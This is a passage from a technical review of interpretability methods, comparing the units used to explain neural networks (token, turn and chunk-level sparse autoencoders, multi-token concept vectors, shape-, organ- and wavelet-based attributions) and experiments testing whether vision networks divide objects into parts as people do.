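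A dictionary can also leave out useful context that the activations contain. Sainsbury and colleagues predicted deaths in intensive care from the first 48 hours of each patient's record, and measured how often the prediction ranked a patient who died above one who survived. On one hospital dataset, the full activations scored 0.914, token counts 0.864 and SAE features 0.836. On another, the gap between the activations and the SAE features was only 0.009.

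### Information that a model holds but doesn't use

A line break in a poem has almost no meaning of its own, so it is a good test of what context a token can pick up. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, gave language models the first line of a rhyming couplet, ending in a word such as "fright". They trained a linear classifier to predict the last word of the model's second line from the activation at the line break, about eight tokens earlier. In the largest models of three families, this classifier did much better than one trained on the first word of the new line. In ordinary text, predictions eight tokens ahead were no better than guessing from word frequencies.

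An SAE could in principle find a feature for the coming rhyme at that line break. To test whether the models use the rhyme information there, Ma and Rui replaced the activation at the line break with one from a poem with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, up to 63 per cent of the second lines switched to the other rhyme. Almost none switched in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, which kept using the activation at the last word of the first line even though the line break also contained the information.

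The 63 per cent figure comes from only five pairs of poems, with a confidence interval of 48 to 78 per cent, but the contrast with the other two models is clear. A feature can therefore describe a real pattern at a position even if the model doesn't use the pattern there. To find out where the model uses it, researchers have to intervene as well as find features.

### One token, many roles

Zhang and Wang (2026) argue in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* that patches and tokens are not equally good units. Their test is whether the mapping u from concepts to units is one-to-one, or injective, so that different concepts correspond to different units (if c₁ ≠ c₂, then u(c₁) ≠ u(c₂)). If two concepts share a unit, we can't tell from a high score for that unit which concept mattered.

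According to Zhang and Wang, a patch in an ordinary image model usually has only a few possible readings, which are closely related. A patch that shows a dog's ear might matter for its shape, colour or texture, or because it is an ear. A text token can have more varied roles. In "Socrates is human; all humans are mortal; therefore Socrates is mortal", the token "Socrates" is a particular word with a capital letter, a person's name, the subject of a premise and a stand-in for any individual in a logical pattern. A score for the token can't separate these roles.

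The argument about text is convincing, but the one about images assumes much of its conclusion, because the concepts Zhang and Wang have in mind are objects, parts and textures, which occupy compact regions. Patches are no better than tokens for concepts such as a yellow tint or the distance between two wheels. The objection also applies mainly to attribution scores for tokens, because the activation at "Socrates" can contain all of these roles along different directions. Zhang and Wang themselves propose SAE features as the better unit.

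Their framework extends the one-to-one requirement to the whole dictionary, so each feature should represent one concept and no two features should represent the same concept. The dictionary should cover all the concepts, and every feature should become active for some input. Only a few features should be active at a time, because people can't follow an explanation with a thousand terms.

Zhang and Wang tested more than 600 SAEs against these criteria. To check whether a feature stood for one concept, they had a language model describe it, then rank three new examples by how strongly each should activate it. The model got the whole order right 61.8 per cent of the time for the quarter of features that account for the largest share of activity, and 64.1 per cent for the rest. Guessing would give about 17 per cent. The most active features did slightly worse, even though they matter most in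 an explanation. They were also more likely to have near-duplicates.

Some of these duplicates split one pattern according to the token where it occurs. In one dictionary, one feature was active mainly at "the" and another mainly at possessives such as "whose". The first was active 316 times and the second 57 times, but they were active together only seven times. Their directions were still similar, and adding either one to the model's activations usually raised the probability of the same next word. Token boundaries can therefore influence a dictionary even when the network represents nearly the same thing at both tokens.

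### Reasoning features that depend on a few words

Reasoning is a natural test for single-token dictionaries because the evidence for it is spread over many words. Several research groups have reported SAE features for reasoning, usually by looking for features more active on worked solutions than on other text. But worked solutions also contain many words such as "wait" and "therefore". *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such words alone are enough to activate the features.

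They compared two collections of step-by-step reasoning with ordinary web text, all in pieces of 64 tokens. For each feature, they recorded its highest activation in every piece and calculated

d = (mean on reasoning text − mean on ordinary text) / pooled standard deviation.

The 100 features with the highest d became the candidates. For each one, the researchers found the tokens that activated it most and inserted a few of them into ordinary text. They tried putting three single tokens at the start, scattering them through the text, and replacing random words with them. They also tried inserting sequences of two or three tokens, and tokens together with the words that usually precede them. They then calculated d again, this time between the altered and the original text, and classified each feature by the largest effect.

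Across 22 combinations of model, layer and reasoning dataset, the inserted tokens significantly raised the activation of 45 to 90 per cent of the candidates, counting effects as small as d = 0.2. In the 14 main combinations, 23 to 66 of the 100 candidates showed a large effect (d of at least 0.8).

Ma and colleagues then examined 248 of the features that had passed this test. A language model guessed what each feature detected, then wrote text that contained no reasoning but should activate the feature. It also paraphrased real reasoning so that the feature would stay inactive. After up to ten rounds of attempts per feature, none of the 248 met the standard for a genuine reasoning feature. Many activated on phrases such as "Let's break down" or "We are given".

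Ma and colleagues explain the result with a simplified model of sparsity. Suppose a reasoning text's activation contains a cue of size 3, always in the same direction, and a reasoning component that is spread over 100 other directions and varies with the wording. If the component has a size of 0.3 in each direction, its total length is √(100 × 0.09), which is also 3. With λ = 1, the cue is reduced to 2.5 and the other 100 values become zero. They also proved a general version: the expected squared size of what remains of the spread-out component shrinks exponentially as the number of directions grows. The network can therefore represent reasoning as strongly as the cue, while the dictionary keeps only the cue.

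Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the tests were demanding. A feature that usually tracked reasoning could still fail if a thorough search found a few exceptions. The selection step may also have favoured token detectors, because it used each feature's highest activation at any single token. A feature that was moderately active throughout an argument would have been less likely to reach the top 100.

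Ma and colleagues limit their conclusion to individual features chosen in this way. They don't rule out that models represent reasoning across many features, or that some features mix cues with reasoning. They advise treating a difference in activation as a hypothesis and then trying to disprove it with inserted words and paraphrases. If the evidence for reasoning is spread over many tokens, researchers could also change the unit before training the dictionary, for example by averaging activations over whole passages.

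## The case for larger or differently shaped units

Some researchers hold that no unit is correct in general. Prabhakaran and colleagues argue that the choice of unit is a central design decision because it determines what an explanation can express. On this view, a researcher who wants to know whether a model detects sarcasm should use a unit about as long as a sarcastic remark, and a researcher who suspects that a classifier relies on fine stripes should use a unit that separates fine detail from coarse outlines. If nobody knows what to look for, it makes sense to try several units and compare the results.

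### Averaging over a whole turn

The simplest larger unit for text is an average. In a conversation with a chatbot, a turn is one message from either side. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, trained a sparse autoencoder on whole turns. For a turn of T tokens with activations x₁ to x_T, the autoencoder receives only

x̄ = (x₁ + x₂ + … + x_T) / T

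and learns to rebuild it from about 128 active features. The average has as many numbers as a single activation, so the usual training code works without changes.

Much of a token's activation concerns that particular word and what is likely to follow it. This part varies from token to token, so averaging over tokens largely cancels it. A pattern with the same direction at every token, such as the topic or tone, keeps its full size, but a cue of size 3 at only one of 128 tokens shrinks to about 0.02. The average also discards the order of the activations, so it preserves the fact that an apology came before a refusal only if individual activations already encode it.

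Der and colleagues measured loss as squared error divided by the squared size of the activation, so an autoencoder that always returned zero would have a loss of 1. The turn-averaged dictionary had a loss of 0.097 on averages but 1.799 on single tokens, which is worse than returning zero. An ordinary per-token dictionary had a loss of 0.162 on single tokens and 0.355 on averages.

In one conversation, a chatbot said that the highest number below 100 without the digit 9 is 95 (it is 88). The active turn-averaged features included one for incorrect answers to such puzzles. The active per-token features covered digits and numerical reasoning, but none concerned the error. Der and colleagues picked this example by hand for its contrast, so their tests on 2,000 turns are better evidence. In one test, a language model read descriptions of a turn's active features and tried to identify the turn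 among ten texts. In another, it compared two lists of features with a 24-field summary of the turn and chose the more complete list.

| Test | Turn-averaged features | Per-token features, ranked by their highest activation |
|---|---|---|
| Found the right text among ten | 73.9% | 95.0% |
| Average share of completeness comparisons won | 87.9% | 67.0% |

Each unit did better on the test that suited it, because unusual details make a text easy to pick out and general traits make a description complete. The fields of the summary were general traits, such as content, form and voice. The gap was much smaller on a numerical measure of similarity to the same fields, at 0.663 against 0.617.

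Der and colleagues also built a nested dictionary in which half of the features were trained to rebuild the average and the full set to rebuild each token. Its errors were 0.116 on averages and 0.167 on tokens, close to those of the two specialised dictionaries. Yet its feature lists won only 31.5 per cent of the completeness comparisons. A dictionary can therefore rebuild activations well at both scales and still describe a text poorly.

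Larger units also make long texts easier to analyze. To trace how features in earlier layers affect later ones, researchers draw a graph with a node for each active feature. For a conversation of ten turns and 250 tokens, a graph over four layers has about 5,000 nodes if the unit is the turn and 128,000 if it is the token.

### Chunk-level autoencoders

Most text doesn't come in turns. Wang and colleagues cut ordinary documents into *chunks* of 32, 64, 128, 256 or 512 tokens, and treated the length of the unit and the training target as separate choices. Each training example is a pair of neighbouring chunks, A and B, from one document. The language model processes them separately, so no activation in A contains information from B. If μ_A and μ_B are the average activations and ŷ is the autoencoder's output, the three versions work as follows:

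- *Mean-Chunk* rebuilds the chunk it receives, by minimising |ŷ(μ_A) − μ_A|².
- *Cross-Chunk* predicts the neighbour, by minimising |ŷ(μ_A) − μ_B|² and the same error from B to A.
- *Joint-Chunk* does both. All of its features rebuild μ_A, but only the first half of the dictionary predicts μ_B. In the main experiments, rebuilding had a weight of 0.8 and prediction 0.2.

Suppose A describes a volcanic eruption and B describes the evacuation that followed. A's topic helps to predict B, but its punctuation and exact wording hardly do. Cross-Chunk therefore does better when it uses its limited number of active features to represent the topic, while Mean-Chunk still benefits from recording any wording that survives in the average.

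Wang and colleagues compared these versions with two token-level autoencoders, the standard BatchTopK and Temporal, which encourages neighbouring tokens to have similar features. All five autoencoders were trained on activations from layer 21 of the language model Qwen3.5-9B-Base, using the same one billion tokens. Each had 65,536 features, with an average of 128 active per token in the token-level autoencoders and per chunk in the others.

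| Test | Best chunk-level result | Best token-level result |
|---|---|---|
| High-level features in a random sample of 1,000 | 34.8% (Mean-Chunk) | 17.2% (BatchTopK) |
| Right passage among the top five | 77.0% (Cross-Chunk) | 64.1% (Temporal) |
| Backtracking found without cue words | 66% (Mean-Chunk) | Under 5% (both) |

For the first test, a language model read ten texts that strongly activated a feature. The feature counted as high-level if at least six texts shared a stable meaning or function and no simple rule about wording or format explained the pattern. Averaging doubled the share of high-level features, though about two thirds of Mean-Chunk's features still did not qualify.

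In the retrieval test, each method received one passage and had to find another from the same document among 749 candidates of equal length. The two passages shared at most 10 per cent of their distinct words, so matching words helped little. Guessing would put the right passage in the top five less than 1 per cent of the time. Cross-Chunk's lead is substantial, but the test suits it particularly well because it was trained to predict another passage from the same document.

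Backtracking means revising a plan after meeting an obstacle. "The route is blocked; let's return and try another" is an example that doesn't use the cue word "wait", whereas "Please wait by the entrance" uses the word but involves no backtracking. Wang and colleagues used a language model to write 500 passages for each of five kinds of reasoning. For each kind, they chose one feature using 400 of the passages, and set its detection threshold so that it fired on at most 5 per cent of ordinary documents. The language model then wrote two versions of each of the other 100 passages, one with the reasoning but no cue words and one with the cue words but no reasoning.

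This design deals well with the problem that supposed reasoning features may only detect a few words. However, the rewriting removed the words that had most activated the token-level features, and Wang and colleagues did not similarly find and remove words that chunk-level features might depend on. They defend this choice by arguing that useful examples of reasoning often lack such words. On the original passages, Temporal found the most reasoning.

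The combined score averages how often a method detects reasoning in passages with no cues and how often it correctly ignores passages with cues but no reasoning. A detector that never fired would get 50 per cent. BatchTopK got 46.6 per cent and Temporal 25.9, so Temporal's features fired on at least 48 per cent of the passages with cues but no reasoning. Three versions of Joint-Chunk with other weights got 59.2 to 64.0 per cent. The chunk-level features are clearly better here, but still far from reliable.

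The matched design also helps to separate the effect of the unit from the effect of the training target. Wang and colleagues measured how often a paper's nearest neighbours came from the same field, in a set of research papers from eight fields. The share was 66.7 per cent for BatchTopK, 66.6 for Mean-Chunk and 70.6 for Cross-Chunk. Averaging alone made almost no difference on this test, and the improvement came from predicting the neighbouring chunk, so when a method with a larger unit does better, the unit may not be the reason.

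### Linking tokens, and encoding reasoning steps

An autoencoder can also use context without averaging. Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, introduced the Temporal method, which still encodes one token at a time. It reserves a fifth of the features for high-level content and trains them to rebuild as much of the activation as they can. An extra term in the loss then rewards them for being similar at neighbouring tokens of the same text and different across texts. In simplified form, the term for one token is

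−log [ exp(s_own) / (exp(s_own) + sum of exp(s_other) over the other texts) ],

where s_own is the similarity to the previous token in the same text and s_other is the similarity to a token from another text. With one other text, similarities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.37. If the features were the same everywhere, both similarities would be 1 and the loss would rise to 0.69, so the autoencoder can't succeed by making its features constant.

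Bhalla and colleagues looked for features that separated the answers people preferred from those they rejected in a dataset for training safer chatbots. Besides features for violence and crime, they found features for formal language and quotations, which led them to a flaw in the data. The rejected answers tended to be longer because raters often preferred a short, irrelevant reply to a harmful one that followed the request.

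Changing the loss also changed which concepts were easiest to find. In one experiment, Bhalla and colleagues had the loss compare each token with a random one up to 24 positions earlier, instead of the one just before it. Simple classifiers using only five features were then 11 percentage points more accurate at identifying which question a token came from, but 10 points less accurate at identifying its part of speech. Accuracy on the question's subject fell by only 2 points.

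The method assumes that high-level content changes slowly. This assumption fits a topic, but not the moment when a speaker contradicts an earlier statement. Der and colleagues object that features for general concepts often activate at scattered positions in a text, and that a smoothness term discourages such features.

A worked solution divides naturally into steps. The method in *Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation* (2026) encodes one reasoning step together with all the steps before it, then regenerates the words of that step from the sparse code and the earlier steps. The code therefore needs to hold only what the new step adds. Cross-Chunk has nearly the opposite bias, because it favours whatever a passage shares with its neighbour. For a proof about triangles, Cross-Chunk would tend to keep "triangles", while the step-level code would be more likely to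 keep "rules out the second case". The step-level method still depends on someone deciding where each step ends, and a pattern that develops over several steps has no single code.

### Concepts that need more than one token

Sometimes the network's activation is adequate but the vocabulary for describing it is too small. Suppose a language model has to name the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light. To answer "event horizon", it should first work out that the object is a black hole. J-lens, an existing tool, translates an activation into the vocabulary tokens that it makes more likely later on. Here it ranks "black" eighth, but that token could equally be the start of "black coffee".

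Gong, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, extended such tools to whole phrases with a method called Concept Lens:

1. Take promising first tokens from the existing tool, such as "black".
2. Have the model complete each one in light of the original text, giving candidates such as "black hole".
3. Place each candidate in a fixed prompt that asks the model to remember it and then continues with "The capital of France is Paris."
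4. Average the activations at selected positions in that unrelated sentence, after subtracting what is normally there. The result is a vector for the whole phrase.
5. Rank the phrases and single tokens together by how closely their directions match the original activation.

Adding the vectors for "black" and "hole" wouldn't work as well, because "hole black" would have the same sum. To check the derived vectors, Gong and colleagues split 500 words that are normally single tokens into fragments, for example "airport" into "air" and "port". The vector derived from the fragments was closest to the original word's vector in 98.0 to 99.8 per cent of cases, depending on the model. Simply using the fragments' own vectors reached at most 66.8 per cent.

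Averaged over five models, the full method put the expected phrase in the top ten for 36.6 per cent of 2,400 prompts. Replacing J-lens with an improved tool, R-lens, raised this to 54.5 per cent, while a method with a fixed list of phrases reached 21.7 per cent. The measure is generous because it counts a success at any one of many middle layers. Most failures came from the search for candidates. When the researchers added the right phrase to the list of candidates themselves, it reached the top ten in 80.2 to 98.8 per cent of cases. Concept Lens can therefore miss a phrase if the phrase's first token ranks too low.

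Gong and colleagues also replaced one phrase's vector with another's and left the prompt unchanged. The answer that fitted the new phrase then entered the model's top ten in 27.6 to 60.9 per cent of trials, compared with at most 4.8 per cent for random vectors. This is good evidence that the vectors affect the model's later steps. Gong and colleagues acknowledge, though, that the model may answer a question that seems to require "black hole" without representing that phrase along the way.

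### Nested shapes in photographs

MorphoSHAP, a method from Prabhakaran and colleagues, makes a similar change for images by using nested shapes as the Shapley players. It splits the pixels at a brightness level into connected regions that are darker or lighter than that level, then fills any holes in them. In an image of a white clock face with dark hands on a grey wall, the face becomes a complete disc even though the hands interrupt it. After MorphoSHAP repeats this at many levels, any two shapes are either separate or nested, as the hands are inside the face. It then discards shapes that overlap too much with others.

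The method labels each remaining shape with one of eight sizes, from under 1 per cent of the picture to at least half, and one of six names: elongated, circle, triangle, rectangle, polygon or complex. An explanation might be that a large elongated structure and a small circular one support the prediction. These names mean the same thing in every picture, so researchers can also summarise a whole category, which they can't do directly with superpixels.

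Prabhakaran and colleagues tested MorphoSHAP on five datasets and three networks. A high insertion score means the network's confidence returned quickly as they restored the most important units, and a low deletion score means confidence fell quickly as they removed those units.

| Pictures | Insertion: MorphoSHAP | Insertion: best other method | Deletion: MorphoSHAP | Deletion: best other method |
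|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects | 0.876 | 0.847 | 0.126 | 0.144 |
| Galaxies | 0.876 | 0.843 | 0.116 | 0.074 |
| Satellite photographs | 0.885 | 0.683 | 0.116 | 0.197 |
| Birds | 0.889 | 0.907 | 0.257 | 0.280 |
| Tissue samples | 0.820 | 0.552 | 0.144 | 0.139 |

These results are strong, but they reflect the size of the units as well as the quality of the explanations. The researchers added or removed one whole unit at a time, and each method used its own units. A single MorphoSHAP step can restore half of the picture, while a pixel method needs many steps to restore the same area.

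The ablations, which change one setting at a time, also show how much the insertion score depends on the units. Testing 4,096 combinations instead of 32 raised the score only from 0.871 to 0.875. Using four size levels instead of eight lowered it to 0.737, and spacing the eight levels differently raised it to 0.898. Replacing removed shapes with black instead of grey lowered it to 0.786.

In the user study, 43 people preferred MorphoSHAP's explanations to those of Grad-CAM, a common heat-map method, but didn't recognise more objects with them. When they compared the two methods' heat maps side by side, they chose MorphoSHAP 60.1 per cent of the time and Grad-CAM 15.2 per cent. When they saw only the most important part of a picture and chose its category from a short list, they were right 89.7 per cent of the time with MorphoSHAP and 91.7 per cent with Grad-CAM.

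MorphoSHAP's names are less dependable than its outlines. On about 500 photographs of traffic signs, whose true shapes are known, the better of two naming methods found and named the right shape 74 per cent of the time. The name "complex" covers every shape that the other names don't fit. It was the leading shape for 80 per cent of residential areas in satellite photographs, which tells a user very little. In the summary for street signs, the figure for rectangles is 46.2 per cent in the paper's text but 10 per cent in the accompanying table.

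A shape can get credit for a smaller shape nested inside it, a problem that superpixels don't have. A pixel stays visible as long as any shape containing it is present, so the clock's hands remain in the picture whenever the face does. Suppose a classifier uses only the hands, and both shapes survive the filter. Either shape alone is enough for the prediction, because the face includes the hands. Each shape therefore has a Shapley value of 0.5, and the face gets half of the credit although the classifier ignores everything on it except the hands.

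Every MorphoSHAP unit is a connected region that differs in brightness from its surroundings. The method can assign credit to a circle, but not to the distance between two circles or the texture inside one, because neither is a unit. It never removes pixels that belong to no shape, so they can't receive credit either.

### Organs, grid cells and hybrids in medical scans

*Efficient KernelSHAP Explanations for Patch-based 3D Medical Image Segmentation* (Brioso, Sichili and colleagues, 2026) compared three units on the same network, which marks lymph nodes and the spleen in whole-body CT scans used to plan radiotherapy. The first unit was a whole organ, outlined by another model, with about nine organs in the area under study. The second was a cell in a regular three-dimensional grid. The third was a hybrid, made by cutting the grid cells along organ boundaries. The researchers removed units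 by giving them the density of air, and calculated Shapley values for different aspects of the network's output.

To test the scores, they removed the most important units first, then repeated the test removing the least important first. The table gives the average gap between the two results, adjusted for the range of each output. A larger gap means the scores better separate important units from unimportant ones.

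| What the scores explain | Whole organs | Grid cells | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuing to mark tissue that the network originally marked | 0.68 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Overlap with the original outline | 0.59 | 0.84 | 0.70 |
| Marking tissue that it did not originally mark | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.67 |

Grid cells did best on the first two questions, but Brioso and colleagues warn against concluding that they are the best unit. A grid cell can contain the lymph node itself, and removing the node stops the network from marking it. This can raise the scores for grid cells without showing which surrounding anatomy influenced the result, which is what a doctor would want to know. The hybrid did best on new, mistaken marks, perhaps because different areas of one organ can have opposite effects.

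The study covered only eight scans and included no feedback from doctors on whether the explanations helped. Still, the best unit changed with the question even though the network, the scans and the scoring rule stayed the same. The same warning applies to MorphoSHAP's benchmarks, because the results of a removal test with different units depend on the units as well as the scores.

### Scale instead of location

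Shapes, organs and grid cells are all regions of an image. A *wavelet transform* rewrites an image as a list of coefficients, each of which measures the amount of detail at one scale near one place. In the simplest version, two neighbouring pixels with values 10 and 6 are replaced by their average, 8, and half their difference, 2. No information is lost, because the original values can be recovered as 8 + 2 and 8 − 2.

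Suppose a model detects edges by subtracting the second pixel from the first, which gives 10 − 6 = 4. Attribution to pixels gives the first pixel +10 and the second −6, as if one supported the answer and the other opposed it. A wavelet transform instead represents the pixels by their average, 8, and half their difference, 2. The model's output is twice the half-difference, so attribution to these units gives the average 0 and the half-difference 4, which describes an edge detector much better.

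The method in *Assessment of the Reliablity of a Model's Decision by Generalizing Attribution* (2023) hides groups of wavelet coefficients, rebuilds the image without them and records how the prediction changes. Its scores can show that a classifier used details two to four pixels wide around an animal's ear, whereas an ordinary heat map would only mark the ear. *One Wave To Explain Them All* (2024) presents a faster approach, which calculates how sensitive the output f is to each coefficient z by the chain rule:

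∂f/∂z = (∂f/∂x) · (∂x/∂z),

where x is the original input. The same formula works for sound and three-dimensional scans, where superpixels made for photographs don't apply.

Wavelets can capture some concepts that regions divide up. An even yellow tint changes only the coefficients for the coarsest scale, so its attribution is not split among hundreds of patches. But a wheel contains both fine and coarse detail, so its evidence is spread over many coefficients, and no single coefficient represents the distance between two wheels.

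A method can work from coarse to fine and still score individual pixels. In *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) start from a blank image and gradually add the photograph's dominant patterns, then its fine detail, adding up the model's sensitivity to each pixel along the way. This produces cleaner heat maps, but each score still belongs to a pixel, so a user can't tell whether the coarse pattern or the fine detail at that pixel mattered.

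### Whether the network itself uses the unit

A unit can be useful for describing a network even if the network doesn't compute with that unit as a whole. A standard image classifier, for example, has no step that divides a photograph into MorphoSHAP's shapes. In a language model, self-attention could compute something close to an average over a passage, but a dictionary of averages can find a topic even if the model computes no such average. Better retrieval or clearer feature descriptions therefore don't show that the model computes with passages.

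Researchers can get closer to an answer by changing the activations. Der and colleagues added a feature's direction at every token of a turn and measured the effect on features in later layers. The effects almost always had the predicted sign, though their sizes matched the predictions less well for turn-averaged features than for per-token ones. Wang and colleagues also added feature directions at every position and found that Mean-Chunk steered the model's text towards the intended concept best.

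But an intervention on every token can't show which tokens the model reads the concept from. If the model read the tone of a message only from its last token, adding "sarcastic" everywhere would still work, because it would change that token too. Ma and Rui's work on rhymes makes this plausible, since two of their models carried information about the rhyme at the line break but used it from an earlier word. Adding the same direction to one token at a time, and comparing the results with adding it everywhere, would help show whether the model reads a concept from a whole passage or from a single position.

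## Do networks divide images as people do?

An explanation method that uses the palm and fingers of a hand as its units loses little if the network also represents the hand as a palm and five fingers. But if the network represents the hand as skin texture, or as a single outline, those units impose a division that people make and the network doesn't. The output of a concept discovery method can't show which is true, because the method builds every concept from the units it receives. Several research groups have therefore tested networks more directly, mostly by adapting experiments on human vision.

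### Natural and unnatural cuts

People searching among whole shapes are slow to notice a gap at a concave corner, where the minima rule puts a part boundary, and faster to notice a gap elsewhere. Jacob, Pramod and colleagues (2021), in *Qualitative similarities and differences in visual object representations*, turned this finding into a test for networks. They gave a network three pictures: a whole object, the same object cut between its natural parts, and the same object cut at an unnatural place. At each layer they measured how far the activations for the two cut objects were from those for the whole. If d_n is the distance for the natural cut and d_u the distance for the unnatural one, the part processing index is

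(d_u − d_n) / (d_u + d_n).

If the distance is 4 for the natural cut and 6 for the unnatural one, the index is 2/10, or 0.2. A positive index matches human perception, because to people an object cut at its natural joints still looks much like the whole.

The main network in the study was VGG-16, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. Its index was positive in some middle layers but negative in the later ones, where the natural cut changed the representation more than the unnatural cut did. A copy with random weights showed no such decline, which suggests that learning to classify photographs caused it.

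A second experiment avoided gaps, which might affect a network for reasons unrelated to parts. Jacob and colleagues took seven objects that can each be divided in a natural or an unnatural way, and recombined the pieces into 49 objects of each kind. They fitted a formula that predicts how differently the network represents two objects by adding up terms for pairs of their pieces. The formula fits human search times better when it uses natural pieces. For VGG-16, the choice of pieces made little difference in most layers, although natural pieces had a temporary advantage in some of the later ones.

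Jacob and colleagues counted a property as present only if it appeared in a network's last layer. By that standard, all five of the trained networks they tested lacked human-like parts. The standard makes sense for a study of classification, but many concept discovery methods read earlier layers, and VGG-16 had a positive index in some of them. The test pictures were also simple artificial shapes. Jacob and colleagues reply that people respond sensibly to such pictures without practice. That is a fair answer to whether networks see as people do, but a network could still use parts in photographs and not detect them in silhouettes.

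The networks in that study are now old. In *MindSet*, Biscione, Montero and colleagues (2026) present a toolbox of 30 psychological experiments for networks and run nine of them on 15 image classifiers, including several vision transformers and recent convolutional networks. One of the nine, Decomposition, is a natural-cut test, but its results appear only in the appendix.

Each picture in the Decomposition set shows two silhouettes that touch at one point. The natural split moves the two shapes apart. The unnatural split leaves them touching but cuts a piece off one of them. Some pictures use familiar shapes such as circles and triangles, and others use unfamiliar blobs.

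Many of the networks represented the natural split as more similar to the original, as people would. In the largest ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, the average difference in similarity was 0.212 for blobs and 0.125 for familiar shapes, on a scale where 1 means two activations point in the same direction. Biscione and colleagues call this their most promising result among the similarity tests, but describe the differences as "far from decisive". They can't explain why the pattern was weaker for familiar shapes, and it also varied across networks and layers.

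The result also has an explanation that doesn't involve parts. Separating two shapes that touch at one point changes almost no edges, while cutting through a shape creates two new ones. A network that detected only local edges would therefore represent the natural split as more similar to the original. The visual search experiments with people controlled for this better, because both gaps had the same length and direction. Two complete shapes that barely touch are also much easier to tell apart than a finger and the palm it joins.

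The older convolutional networks failed the natural-cut test, and some newer networks pass an easier version of it. Neither result justifies assuming that part-shaped units match how a network itself divides images. Testing the newer networks with matched gaps and smoothly joined parts would be more informative.

### When loose pieces are enough

A network might not need to divide objects at all if it can recognise them from scattered details. Ghorbani and colleagues tested whether it can, using the concepts that ACE had found by grouping superpixels. For each of 100 categories, they made 100 images by placing examples of the four most important concepts at random on a blank background, and gave them to the classifier, Inception-V3. It classified more than 80 per cent of the images correctly for 20 of the categories, including "zebra", and more than 40 per cent for over half of the categories.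 Guessing among 1,000 categories would be right 0.1 per cent of the time.

Many categories did much worse than "zebra". The loss of the arrangement may explain this, but so could the blank background or the absence of less important concepts.

Ghorbani and colleagues connect their result with research on bag-of-local-features models. Wieland Brendel and Matthias Bethge built such networks, called BagNets, which add up evidence from small windows of the image, ignoring where each window was. Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, report that BagNets reach 41 per cent accuracy on ImageNet with windows 9 pixels wide and 61 per cent with windows 33 pixels wide. In a picture 224 pixels square, a 9-pixel window covers less than 0.2 per cent of the area. It might contain some fur or the edge of an eye,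 but hardly ever a whole head or wheel.

Robert Geirhos and colleagues made pictures with the shape of one category and the texture of another, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. People answered "cat", but convolutional networks trained on ImageNet tended to answer "elephant". This preference for texture over shape is called texture bias. *Capturing the objects of vision with neural networks* (Peters and Kriegeskorte, 2021) describes a more general contrast. People pick out separate objects and keep track of them even when something hides them from view, whereas convolutional networks "represent things as stuff", meaning as textures and materials.

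Pictures with conflicting cues show which cue a network favours, but not how much it uses each one. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) revised the earlier account in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* by suppressing shape, texture and colour separately and measuring how much performance fell. They found that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape, such as a short stretch of outline, and that modern designs and training methods can greatly reduce this reliance. Networks for ordinary photographs relied most on shape, those for medical images on colour, and those for satellite and aerial images more on texture. A unit that follows the outline of a part would therefore suit some networks better than others, even if all of them worked from local evidence.

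An experiment by Nicholas Baker and James Elder, which Biscione and colleagues include in their toolbox, fits this revised account. Baker and Elder mirrored the top half of an animal's silhouette and joined it to the bottom half. This "Frankenstein" version keeps most of the local outline but has the wrong overall shape. People recognised these silhouettes much less often than intact ones, while the networks recognised both about equally well.

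These experiments show that local pieces can be sufficient for a prediction, but not that the pieces are parts in the human sense. A piece of zebra skin may be enough for the network to predict "zebra", but a piece that runs from the belly onto a leg would probably work just as well. The superpixel algorithm sets the edges of each piece, and the stitched-image test does not show that the network treats those edges as boundaries. To test for parts, a researcher could scatter two sets of equal-sized pieces, one cut along part boundaries and one cut across them. If both sets gave the same accuracy, the network would need the texture or local outline inside the pieces, but not the parts themselves.

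Sufficiency is therefore a reason to use small units, but it supports random crops and the model's own patches as much as units shaped like parts, such as fingers and wheels.

### The shape of the whole

A network could also differ from people in the opposite way, by responding to the overall shape without dividing it. Psychologists compare responses to overall shape and detail using large shapes made of small ones, such as a big circle of little squares. People notice a change in the large shape more easily than a change in the small ones, which is called the global advantage. Jacob and colleagues found this advantage in an untrained copy of VGG-16 but in none of their five trained networks, which were more sensitive to the small shapes. They speculate that ImageNet encourages attention to detail because about 90 of its 1,000 categories are kinds of dog.

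In a larger study, *Brain-like emergent properties in deep networks*, Rajesh, Jacob and Arun (2024) tested 32 networks on 15 properties of human perception or of neurons in the visual system, and found the global advantage in some newer networks. Of the designs they compared, only plain vision transformers came near the human preference for overall shape. Two related designs, Swin and DeiT, did not, and Rajesh and colleagues point out that both have more in common with convolutional networks. Swin processes the image in local windows, and DeiT learns partly by imitating a convolutional network.

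Two other properties in the study concern how a network combines different aspects of an object, and both were largely absent:

- *Relative size*: some neurons in monkeys respond more similarly to two versions of an object if both of its parts grow or shrink together than if one grows and the other shrinks.
- *Surface invariance*: some neurons separate the shape of a pattern from the shape of the surface it is on, as when stripes bend because the cloth under them bends.

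Jacob and colleagues had earlier listed relative size as present in all the networks they tested, but the effect was far weaker in VGG-16 than in monkeys, so the two studies' findings differ less than they seem to.

None of the 15 properties involves dividing an object into parts, so the study by Rajesh and colleagues can't show whether plain vision transformers divide objects as people do. A network could be very sensitive to the outline of a hand and still have no separate representation of a finger.

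The toolbox experiments add some evidence about relations between parts. In one, a part either moves from above its neighbour to below it, or moves by a similar amount without changing which part is higher. People find the first change much more noticeable, but the 15 networks represented it as no larger than the second and, if anything, slightly smaller.

### The same pieces in a different order

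Doshi and colleagues designed a test that a network can't pass by recognising individual pieces. They used an image generator to make pairs of pictures from the same 16 square pieces. For example, the pieces form a wolf in one order and an elephant in another. The generator starts from random noise and removes a little at each step. At every step, Doshi and colleagues combined its outputs for both orders, so the pieces gradually came to fit both animals.

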